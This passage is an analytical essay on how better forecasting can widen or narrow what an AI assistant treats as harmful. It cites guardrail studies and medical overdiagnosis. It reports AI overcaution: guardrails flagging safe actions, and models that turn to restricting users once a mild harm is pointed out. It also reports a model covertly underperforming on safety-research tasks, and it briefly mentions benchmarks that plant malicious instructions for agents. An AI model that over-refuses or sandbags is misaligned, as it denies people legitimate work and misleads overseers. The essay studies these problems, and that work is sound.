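| Judgements | 95 | 15 |
| Threshold | 140 | 45 |

Some of the 40 plans added by the new forecasts may involve outcomes that the old standard was never trained on. If 28 of the objections rest on familiar outcomes such as heart disease, and 12 on unrated ones such as weakening friendships, those 12 belong with the 10 from the new model, where the standard is also being applied to unrated outcomes. The new forecasts alone then account for 28 plans, unrated outcomes for 22, changed judgements for 15 and the threshold for 45.

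These shares depend on the order of replacement. If the developer lowers the threshold first, the count might rise only from 30 to 45, because the old forecasts include few of the small risks that a lower threshold would catch. Replacing the whole standard might then raise the count to 60, and the new forecasts would add the remaining 80. The forecasts account for 40 of the extra objections in one order and 80 in the other, and neither figure is more correct.

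To find out what to fix, a developer can take the new system and put back one old part at a time. The number of objections falls from 140 to 60 with the old forecasts and to 95 with the old threshold. Suppose it falls to 104 with the old standard. The three reductions are 80, 45 and 36, which add up to 161, although there are only 110 extra objections. The total is too high because some plans reach the threshold only when two parts have changed. Undoing either change clears those plans, so they are counted twice.

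Psychiatry provides an example of the method. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Fabiano and Haslam of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American handbook of mental disorders. The meta-analysis found no general rise in the number of people who qualified for a diagnosis, although many critics had accused the handbook of turning ordinary life into illness. The criteria for some disorders did widen, including those for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. An AI developer should therefore check which plans the assistant flags as well as how many, since the total can stay steady while the standard widens for careers and narrows for sports.

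The method requires some preparation. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) advises teams that use language models as raters to keep a fixed set of prompts and test cases, because a prompt tuned for one version of a model may work less well with the next. If the old standard can't be applied to the terms the new forecasts use, someone also has to restate the outcomes in terms that work with both versions.

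### Which of these changes are drift

A change counts as harm-concept drift only if nobody decided on it. Unrated outcomes are the clearest case, because the AI's standard produces judgements that no person made or approved. Changed judgements count if the raters shift gradually without noticing, as the students did with the dots, but not if a company deliberately rewrites its instructions to raters to cover, for example, emotional harm.

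Longer forecasts also count, though only in the loose sense of the restaurant case. The developer chose to improve the predictions but probably didn't think about which plans the assistant would then oppose.

Deliberately lowering the threshold is not drift, but it may have effects that nobody intended. In the invented example, a developer who tested the lower threshold on the old system would have expected it to add 15 objections. On the upgraded system it added 45, including 30 that nobody had intended.

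## When better forecasts widen the scope and when they narrow it

In the invented rerun of 1,000 plans, the new forecasts accounted for a large share of the extra objections. This may suggest that an assistant will always object to more as it gets better at prediction. The argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant objects to an action when the harm it foresees reaches a fixed threshold.
2. Almost every action has some chance of leading to harm eventually.
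3. As its predictive power grows, the assistant finds more of the ways in which this could happen.
4. Finding more of them raises the foreseen harm of most actions.
5. Therefore, as predictive power grows, more and more actions reach the threshold.

The second premise is close to the claim that every act harms someone, but the fourth is weaker, because better information about heart disease also shows that most career changes won't cause it.

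### One kind of harm and one threshold

Suppose the assistant tracks one kind of harm and objects when its probability reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose also that its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events occur. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30 percent of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability occur in the long run.

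A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day, and the other gives 100 percent on wet days and 0 percent on dry days. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The second forecaster has better information. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one source of information as better than another if people can do at least as well with it in any decision. For forecasts, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, this means that the better source spreads the probabilities further apart around the same average. The average stays the same because a calibrated forecaster's average probability must equal the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm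 happens.

As forecasts improve, the scope of harm can first widen and then narrow. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 plans would cause a certain harm, and an assistant objects to any plan with at least a 10 percent risk of causing it. An assistant with no information about individual plans gives each one a 2 percent risk, so it objects to none. A moderate forecaster gives 100 plans a 15 percent risk and the other 900 a 0.56 percent risk. It objects to the 100, of which 15 would cause harm, and misses 5 harmful plans among the rest. A perfect forecaster objects to exactly the 20 harmful plans.

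With a threshold of 1 percent, the same three forecasters only narrow it:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Flagged at a 10% threshold | Flagged at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 2% for every plan | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 15% for a tenth of plans, 0.56% for the rest | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect | 100% for 2% of plans, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Better forecasts can also temporarily increase the number of plans the assistant objects to. Suppose an upgrade to the moderate forecaster splits its 900 low-risk plans into 450 with no risk and 450 with a risk of 1.1 percent. This is strictly better information, but at the 1 percent threshold the assistant now objects to 550 plans instead of 100. Further upgrades would eventually bring the number down to 20.

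Better information can reduce the number of objections while making them better founded, but it can never lower the average amount by which forecasts exceed the threshold, counting forecasts below it as zero. At the 1 percent threshold, this average rises from 1 percentage point with no information to 1.4 with the moderate forecaster and 1.98 with the perfect one, while the share of plans flagged falls from 100 percent to 2 percent.

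### The most that calibrated forecasts can flag

The base rate also limits how far the scope can widen. Call the base rate b, the threshold t and the share of plans flagged s. Every flagged plan has a forecast of at least t, and no forecast is below zero, so the average forecast is at least s × t. For a calibrated forecaster that average is b. Therefore

s ≤ b / t.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. With a base rate of 2 percent and a threshold of 10 percent, the assistant can flag at most 20 percent of plans, however its forecasts are distributed. It reaches that maximum if it assigns a risk of exactly 10 percent to 200 of 1,000 plans and no risk to the other 800. At a threshold of 1 percent, the formula gives 200 percent, so it doesn't limit how many plans the assistant can flag.

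Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and can choose which investigation to run, but must report the result honestly. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence she convicts nobody, and with full evidence she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Everyone it implicates is then exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, which is the ceiling (0.3 divided by 0.5). A company that wanted its assistant to intervene often could do something similar by choosing which medical or financial data the assistant sees, and the assistant's forecasts would all still be calibrated.

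The ceiling is lower if an assistant's threshold is high compared with the base rate. In the restaurant case, the threshold was very low. Heart disease counted as a harm of 20, so the assistant would reach the threshold of 0.1 at a 0.5 percent probability of heart disease. If more than one career change in 200 causes heart disease, a calibrated assistant with no other information would object to every career change.

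### Objections that the assistant cannot take back

So far the assistant has made one forecast per plan. In practice it might update its forecasts every month, and some of its responses might be irreversible, such as letting a lease deadline pass. Then the number of plans it stops depends on how many forecasts ever reach the threshold, including those that later fall below it.

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) models a related problem, in which people act when their beliefs about a hidden state become pessimistic enough, and their actions can cause a permanent collapse, such as a bankruptcy or a sovereign default. More precise information can make collapse more likely in this model, because it spreads people's beliefs out and pushes more people past the point at which they act.

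The assistant can still stop at most 20 percent of plans. If we freeze each plan's forecast when it first reaches 10 percent, the average across all plans is still 2 percent, which would be impossible if more than 20 percent of them had reached 10 percent. But if the forecasts move in small steps until the truth is known, nearly 20 percent will reach it. The assistant would then stop about 200 plans in every 1,000, although only 20 would have caused harm. If it could withdraw its objections, it would end up objecting only to those 20.

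### More harms, longer horizons and small amounts

This doesn't describe the weak assistant in the restaurant case, which gave heart disease no probability. Some people who leave their jobs do develop heart disease as a result, so the assistant was not calibrated for that harm. The upgrade raised the average forecast above zero instead of spreading the forecasts around the same average, which had the same effect as adding a new kind of harm to the list.

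Adding kinds of harm can widen the scope a great deal. Suppose the assistant has a separate threshold for each kind of harm and independently flags 1 percent of plans for each. The share flagged for at least one of n kinds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9 percent for 5 kinds and 86.6 percent for 200. If 1 percent of plans really do cause each kind of harm, even a perfect forecaster will flag the same 86.6 percent, all of them correctly.

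The calculation assumes that the kinds of harm occur independently and that new kinds are as common as old ones. If the same reckless plans cause all 200 kinds of harm, the assistant still flags only 1 percent of plans. If no plan causes more than one kind, 100 kinds are enough to cover every plan. If each new kind is half as common as the last, starting at 1 percent of plans, the assistant can never flag more than 2 percent in total. A developer who began with the most common harms might therefore see little widening from later additions.

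A longer horizon usually raises the base rate of each harm. If 2 percent of plans cause a harm within five years and the rate stays constant, 7.8 percent cause it within twenty. A perfect forecaster then flags 78 plans in 1,000 instead of 20, and with a 10 percent threshold the ceiling on the share of plans flagged rises from 20 percent to 78 percent. For some harms, this widening eventually stops. Almost all adult users will be dead in 100 years whatever they do, so a standard based only on whether a plan leads to death within 100 years would barely distinguish between plans. It would have to include the years of life lost to tell them apart.

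An assistant can also object to a plan because of several small harms that it would ignore separately. Suppose it foresees that a plan will slightly worsen a user's sleep, diet, posture, savings and friendships, with a harm of 0.02 for each. Together these harms reach the threshold of 0.1, though each is well below it. The share of plans flagged still cannot exceed the average total foreseen harm divided by the threshold, but this ceiling rises whenever the assistant discovers another harmful effect, because the average rises.

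### Counting harms without benefits

Foreseen harm is a sum of terms that are never negative, so each newly discovered effect either increases it or leaves it unchanged. If the assistant also counts benefits, a discovery can make a plan look better.

The restaurant case shows the difference between two rules. Under an "any serious harm" rule, the assistant objects if the foreseen harm from outcomes below the floor of 40 reaches 0.1. Under a net-welfare rule, it objects if leaving lowers the user's expected wellbeing compared with keeping her job. None of the earlier forecasts included how much she would enjoy running a restaurant, so suppose a further upgrade predicts that this will add 17 points to her wellbeing as long as she stays healthy. (The other numbers are the same as before, rounded, with each forecast building on the one above.)

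| Forecast of leaving | Foreseen harm | Any-serious-harm rule | Change in expected wellbeing | Net-welfare rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: loss of income | 0 | Helps | −15 | Objects |
| Strong: adds heart disease that leaving causes | 0.2 | Objects | −12 | Objects |
| Finds that leaving causes more heart disease, but also prevents some | 0.3 | Objects | −12 | Objects |
| Adds enjoyment of the work | 0.3 | Objects | +4 | Helps |

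(The strong forecast improves on −15 because it gives her a 20 percent chance of keeping her income. In the third row, the chance that leaving causes heart disease rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the foreseen harm. The 0.5 percent chance that leaving prevents it keeps her overall risk the same, so her expected wellbeing doesn't change.)

Once the assistant objects under the any-serious-harm rule, no information about her enjoyment can remove the objection. Under the net-welfare rule, the final upgrade removes it, because the added risk of heart disease lowers her expected wellbeing by only about 0.6 points and her enjoyment easily outweighs that.

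But the net-welfare rule isn't always more permissive. In the first row, it makes the assistant object to a loss of income that would leave her well above the floor, because the rule doesn't protect her freedom to make herself somewhat worse off. A designer who wanted to keep that freedom and also count benefits could have the assistant object only when both rules require it to. The assistant would then help her in the first and last rows.

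Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility lies between the two rules because it counts benefits but gives harm extra weight. With a gain of 4 and an expected harm of 0.3, an assistant using it would prefer that she keep her job if its aversion to harm, λ, were 14 or more. At any λ above zero, a plan scores lower after an upgrade that reveals equal amounts of new harm and new benefit, so some of the widening remains even when the assistant counts benefits.

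Developers already ask language models to weigh harms in this way. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, lists considerations for weighing an action's costs and benefits, including how much difference the action makes, how severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it affects.

The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress seemed to have decided that neither the additive's benefits nor the size of the risk should matter, as Merrill (1988) explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*. The threshold is in effect zero, so the formula b / t sets no limit on how much the rule can cover.

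Supporters of the clause expected it to affect few substances, but chemists then became much better at finding traces. Until 1955, they usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of which the methods of 1955 would probably have missed. The clause exempts pesticides on raw crops, so this shows how far detection had improved, not how many substances became illegal. More thorough animal tests also identified more substances that cause cancer. Like the weak assistant, chemists using the older methods had treated what they couldn't detect as absent, so better measurement mostly added to the list.

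The FDA had some control over the clause's reach because it decided what counted as an additive and which animal tests were convincing. Merrill counts only four times that the agency relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. In 1986 it even approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated the risks to people at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals the next year. In January 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it was revoking its authorization of the dye Red No. 3 in food under the clause because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although it does so through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans.

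### Forecasts that are too high

The ceiling on the share of plans flagged assumes that the average forecast equals the base rate b. If the average is m instead, the share can be as high as m / t, where t is the threshold for objecting. Suppose the base rate is 2 percent, the threshold is 10 percent, and an assistant with no information about individual plans overstates every risk fivefold. It gives each of 1,000 plans a 10 percent risk and objects to all of them. A calibrated assistant with the same threshold could object to at most 200.

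An assistant can flag too many items when it moves to a place where harm is rarer. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10 percent of the harmless items but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Suppose the models kept these error rates on a website where only 2 percent of posts are harmful. Llama would flag about 85 percent of all posts, and OLMo would flag more than 10 percent. A calibrated moderator that flags a post when harm is more likely than not would flag at most 4 percent.

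The same problem can arise when a system turns its scores into probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.0875, against 0.138 for a rival filter, Qwen3Guard. But it calculates probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. If only 2 percent of texts were unsafe, a text it scored as 85 percent likely to be unsafe would have only about a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, even if the filter compared the labels perfectly. A developer who knows the base rate can correct for this, but the base rate of something like "harm from changing careers" is hard to find.

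Forecasts can also be too extreme without being too high on average. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. They were right about 70 percent of the time, but almost half of their probability estimates were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. Such errors can cancel out in the average, and the ceiling then holds even though the individual forecasts are misleading.

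Correcting overconfidence can widen the scope. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 by adjusting a single number for each model. For an overconfident model, the adjustment moves every probability towards 50 percent but never past it, so a moderator that acts at 50 percent makes the same decisions as before. An assistant that objects at 10 percent might make different ones. If the correction halves the logarithm of the odds, a forecast of 2 percent becomes 12.5 percent, and the assistant objects to a plan it would previously have let pass.

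### When the claim holds

A single upgrade widens the scope exactly when it raises more plans to the threshold than it drops below it. If the new forecasts are perfect, the scope widens when the share of plans that would actually cause enough harm to meet the threshold is larger than the share the old assistant flagged.

Steady widening needs more than this. Once an assistant has calibrated forecasts for a fixed list of harms and a fixed horizon, better information cannot raise its average foreseen harm, so the ceiling stays where it is. The original argument works only if its fourth premise, that finding more routes to harm raises the foreseen harm of most actions, gives way to these conditions:

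- Each upgrade adds harms, or later years, that earlier forecasts left out or put too low.
- The added harm pushes more unflagged plans up to the threshold than the better information clears.
- The assistant does not count benefits that would offset the added harm.
- The threshold does not rise to compensate.

An assistant told to prevent any serious harm could easily meet the first three, since its developer will probably welcome upgrades that find overlooked dangers. The developer could raise the threshold, but the assistant would then flag fewer plans for each kind of harm. In the calculation with independent harms, if the assistant goes from 5 kinds to 200 and still flags 4.9 percent of plans, it can flag only about one plan in 4,000 for each kind, instead of one in 100. It would stop objecting to 39 of every 40 plans it used to flag for heart disease.

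## Evidence from AI agents and from medicine

Invented numbers can show how better forecasts might widen or narrow the scope of harm, but not which happens more often in practice. Some evidence comes from guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. In 2026 several research groups built guardrails that predict an action's consequences, and measured how much harm the guardrails prevented and how much harmless work they stopped. Medicine has a longer record, because doctors have spent decades detecting disease earlier and predicting who will get it.

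### SafePred and the cost of weak forecasts

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to change the version of Python used by the whole computer while setting up a project. The change would get the project running, but other programs depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judged only the current step would probably allow the change.

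The SafePred guardrail gives a language model each proposed action, along with the state of the screen, the user's task, the agent's recent steps and a set of written safety rules. The model predicts the immediate changes on the screen and the action's later effects on the task, such as creating an obstacle that the agent can't remove. It then lists the rules that the predicted outcomes would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent has to revise its action and its plan. The harm standard is a written list, but the model that forecasts the outcomes also determines which rules they break.

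Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent running on GPT-4o, using two benchmarks. From the 150 desktop computer tasks in OS-Harm, they took the 100 in which the agent may encounter hidden malicious instructions or take a careless shortcut, such as storing a password as plain text. WASP hides malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. With SafePred, the agent kept to the rules in 99 percent of OS-Harm tasks, up from 87 percent, and in 98 percent of WASP tasks, up from 55 percent. It also completed more tasks, 35 percent instead of 22 on OS-Harm and 98 percent instead of 63 on WASP, because SafePred's advice helped it find another way to finish. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred flagged 4.5 percent of safe actions, while three guardrails that don't forecast flagged between 2.5 and 6.2 percent.

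Only a small part of this gain involved delayed harm. The reported percentages imply that 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carried long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports that the agent completed 35 percent of these tasks with SafePred, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44, one more than without a guardrail. A general instruction to behave safely also led the agent to follow the rules in all 44, but it then completed only one of them.

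Forecast quality mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues tried six language models as the forecaster, keeping the agent and rules the same. The agent completed 19 to 38 percent of OS-Harm tasks, depending on the forecaster. With the worst one, it completed slightly fewer tasks than with no guardrail. The researchers report that open models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk.

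The weak assistant in the restaurant case made the opposite mistake: it missed heart disease and objected to nothing. Both errors fit the earlier calculations, in which an uninformed forecaster flagged everything or nothing, depending on the threshold, and one that overstated risks flagged too much. SafePred's score measures broken rules, not probability, so the results don't show whether its weaker forecasters lacked information or overstated risks. In either case, a better forecaster would make the guardrail object to less.

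### DreamGuard and harm that builds up over several steps

Some harms come from a series of steps that each look routine. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a guardrail for such cases. It uses a small network, rather than a language model reasoning about every step, to keep a running numerical summary of what the agent has done and predict how the next action will change that summary. It then scores the danger of the action itself and, separately, the danger that the steps so far are leading towards. The guardrail can stop the agent if either the action alone or the combined evidence looks dangerous enough.

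To train the score for approaching danger, Lin and colleagues gave each hazardous step a target of 1. Harmless steps shortly before it got a target of

exp(−(d − 1) / ρ),

where d is the number of steps until the hazard and ρ controls how quickly the target fades. With ρ = 2 (an invented value), the step just before the hazard gets a 1, like the hazard itself, and a step two places earlier gets 0.37. Beyond a chosen distance the target is zero. The training therefore teaches the guardrail to treat some steps as risky although people had labelled them harmless. This is a widening of the scope of harm, but a deliberate one with a limit that the designers chose.

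On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that accumulate, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps early. Lin and colleagues trained it on other runs from this benchmark and set its thresholds so that only a small share of safe runs would raise an alarm. They applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks and tested SafePred on all four.

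| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs it flagged | Unsafe runs caught by SafePred | Safe runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate rose to between 9.8 and 29.4 percent outside the benchmark used to set its thresholds. SafetyDrift's lower rate of 3.7 percent is also uncertain. Every false-alarm rate that Lin and colleagues report for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, so the 3.7 percent probably represents a single falsely flagged run.

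SafePred did much worse here on SafetyDrift and ASSE-Security than the 4.5 percent reported in its own paper. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues counted whole runs, while Chen and colleagues counted single actions. If a guardrail wrongly flags 4.5 percent of safe actions, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 37 percent of safe ten-step tasks. Users will notice the error rate per task more than the rate per action.

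Lin and colleagues also used ASSE-Security to test DreamGuard with parts removed. Without its initial training in prediction, DreamGuard caught every unsafe run but also flagged 92 percent of safe ones, which supports the SafePred paper's remark about weak forecasters. Scoring the predicted next situation instead of the current one narrowed what DreamGuard flagged as harmful in this test. It flagged 9.8 percent of safe runs instead of 25.4, and caught almost the same share of unsafe ones.

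In live use with an agent running on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9 percent, and the agent's utility on harmless tasks was 90.4 percent. Unlike SafePred, DreamGuard can't suggest a safer alternative when it stops an action, so a false alarm is more likely to end the task.

### When the forecast is available but doesn't help

A guardrail can offer its forecast as advice or use it to block actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared both uses with having no forecast. They tested agents running on four language models, and each model also made the forecasts for its own agent. The scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with rules about access and privacy, were as follows:

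| Agent's model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional | Safety, binding | Completion, no forecast | Completion, optional | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

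Binding forecasts made all four agents safer on these workflows, but they reduced completed work by 0 to 8 points and required about six times as much text processing per task. Optional forecasts made two agents slightly less safe. Agents requested a forecast in only 25 to 47 percent of runs, and some treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead without further checks.

On IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, binding forecasts raised the share of tasks that the Gemini agent finished with confirmed safety from 20 to 33 percent. For the other three agents, the share fell by 0.6 to 7 percentage points. In one run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast still described the strip as live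 but now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would make the danger manageable. The guardrail then allowed the action.

Zhao and colleagues then reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail blocked what it had predicted to be safe and allowed what it had predicted to be risky. The Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, and its completion score fell to 13.7. Because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, a rising safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail has learned to recognise harm unless the agent also keeps completing its tasks.

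Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models predict risk up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench. Several detected a smaller share of the real risks beyond the first action, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions are safe. This counts against the worry that an AI will find danger everywhere as soon as it looks further ahead. But the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so distant forecasts may also have produced more unfounded warnings.

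### How models react to harm at one remove

Designers instructed the guardrails to check for harm. Other experiments test whether a language model without such instructions reacts when its work would indirectly contribute to harm.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models ordinary writing tasks, such as essays and abstracts for grant proposals, and framed them as a competition. In some prompts, a sponsor would fund a harmful cause if the model's text won, while other prompts had no sponsor. They excluded refusals and had other models judge pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Excluding ties, the text written for the harmful cause won 40.5 percent of comparisons overall and only 29.9 percent for grant abstracts. The models wrote worse even though the texts themselves were harmless and the harm would come only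 from what a sponsor did later.

This reaction may be narrow, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. They also had each model rank outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and offered it outcomes from the top or bottom third of its ranking. The top outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models seem to react to a familiar kind of harm without weighing consequences more generally. The mention of a sponsor might also have affected the writing, so comparing the harmful cause with a harmless one would help.

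*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

A foreseen consequence can also make a model more willing to act. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models short dilemmas in which one of the two options broke a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. They added a clause about the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. Most of the shifts they measured, including those from emotional details or a family tie,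 were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people, a clause about consequences produced a similar shift of about 8 points.

In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT and Claude models went from clearly rejecting the ban to clearly choosing it when told about other people's sleepless nights and anxiety. They treated a mild harm to some people, once pointed out, as sufficient reason to restrict someone else, which is close to what worries people about a welfare assistant. Calling the models "more permissive" would be misleading, because they became more willing to restrict what the user could do.

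Other results suggest that such reversals are not typical. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models gave the same answer with and without stated consequences in 73 to 97 percent of dilemmas. Models can also tolerate indirect harm more than direct harm. In *CORDA* (2026), ten models chose to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, in over 90 percent of runs. They were far less willing to sacrifice someone when saving lives meant throwing a person out of a lifeboat or taking a person's organs.

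None of these studies measures harm-concept drift across model generations. To measure it, researchers would need to upgrade a forecaster several times, keep the harm standard and the threshold the same, and count what the system flags as harmful after each upgrade. Chen and colleagues' comparison of six forecasters comes closest, but it covers different models at one time rather than successive versions. Sauter and Schirmer compared older and newer releases. Added context tended to sway newer open models more than their predecessors, while it swayed newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic less. But developers change much more than forecasting between releases, so these differences don't isolate the effect of better prediction.

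### Lower thresholds and earlier detection in medicine

Medicine does have records that cover decades, and they include all of these changes: lower thresholds, better detection and better prediction.

*Changing Disease Definitions* (1999), by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, uses a national health survey to estimate how many American adults would gain a diagnosis under lower thresholds for four conditions. Lowering the cutoff for high cholesterol from 240 to 200 milligrams per decilitre added about 42 million people, an increase of 86 percent. The new cutoff for high blood pressure added about 13 million, or 35 percent, and the one for diabetes added 1.7 million, or 14 percent. With a lower cutoff for being overweight as well, three quarters of adults would have had at least one of the four conditions. The increases differ partly because far more people have cholesterol readings just below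 the old cutoff than have blood sugar just below the old one for diabetes. Similarly, a developer who lowers an AI's threshold for harm can't know how many more plans will count as harmful unless someone has checked how many lie just below the old threshold.

Expert panels chose these cutoffs, so the change was not drift. But the panels had reason to make it because prediction had improved, and long-term studies had linked readings below the old cutoffs to later disease.

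The same thing happened in 2017, when American heart associations lowered the cutoff for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2018), in *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline*, estimated that the share of adults with the condition would rise from 31.9 to 45.6 percent. The share for whom medication was recommended would rise only from 34.3 to 36.2 percent, because the guideline advised most of the newly diagnosed people to change their diet and habits instead.

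Prediabetes is closer to a forecast that has become a diagnosis. People with it don't have diabetes, but their blood sugar is high enough to make diabetes more likely later. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association lowered the threshold for raised fasting blood sugar from 110 to 100 milligrams per decilitre. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 97.6 million adults, or 38 percent, had prediabetes in 2021. Many of them will never develop diabetes. In *Development of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus in People with Intermediate Hyperglycaemia*, Richter and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies that followed people with moderately raised blood sugar, and found that between 33 and 59 percent returned to normal within one to five years.

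In South Korea, better detection widened the range of cases diagnosed as thyroid cancer, though the definition of the disease didn't change. The government began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't include thyroid cancer, but clinics often offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid as an extra for 30 to 50 dollars. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while the death rate from it barely changed. More than 40,000 people received the diagnosis in 2011, and 300 to 400 people die of the disease each year.

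Most of the additional cases were probably overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. If the cancer had instead become more common and early treatment had saved the additional patients, treatment would have had to cancel out a fifteenfold increase almost exactly. Small thyroid tumours are also common in people who die of other causes. The tumours found by the scans were real, but it was a mistake to assume that they were as dangerous as tumours that patients had noticed. Nearly all the patients had surgery to remove some or all of the thyroid, and most people who lose the whole gland need hormone pills for life. When a group of Korean doctors publicly discouraged the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

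This resembles what happens when an AI's model of the world becomes more detailed but its harm standard does not. People learned to treat "cancer" as very harmful when doctors mostly found tumours that made people ill. An assistant could make the same mistake if it learned its harm score for "heart disease" from heart attacks, then began to foresee slight changes in people's arteries and gave them the same score.

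In medicine, better prediction can also narrow the group of people who qualify for treatment. Doctors use risk calculators to decide who should be offered statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a new calculator based on more recent data. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*, found that the new calculator lowered the average estimated ten-year risk for American adults aged 40 to 75 from 8.0 to 4.3 percent. If doctors kept the old threshold, the number of people who qualified for statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. The older calculator had overestimated the risk, like the overstating assistant in the earlier calculation.

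### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Many people in medicine earn money from a wider definition of disease. Korean clinics charged for the scans, and hospitals charged for the operations that followed. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 publications by expert panels on common conditions. Ten proposed widening a definition and one proposed narrowing one. On the panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75 percent of members had ties to industry. Those ties are a possible explanation for the widening, besides better detection, though these figures don't prove that they caused it.

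A developer earns nothing when its guardrail raises an alarm, and it may lose customers if the guardrail keeps interrupting them. But a company that sold insurance or health checks through a welfare assistant would profit from the risks the assistant found, much as the clinics did. A developer might also fear the publicity from one missed disaster more than thousands of small annoyances.

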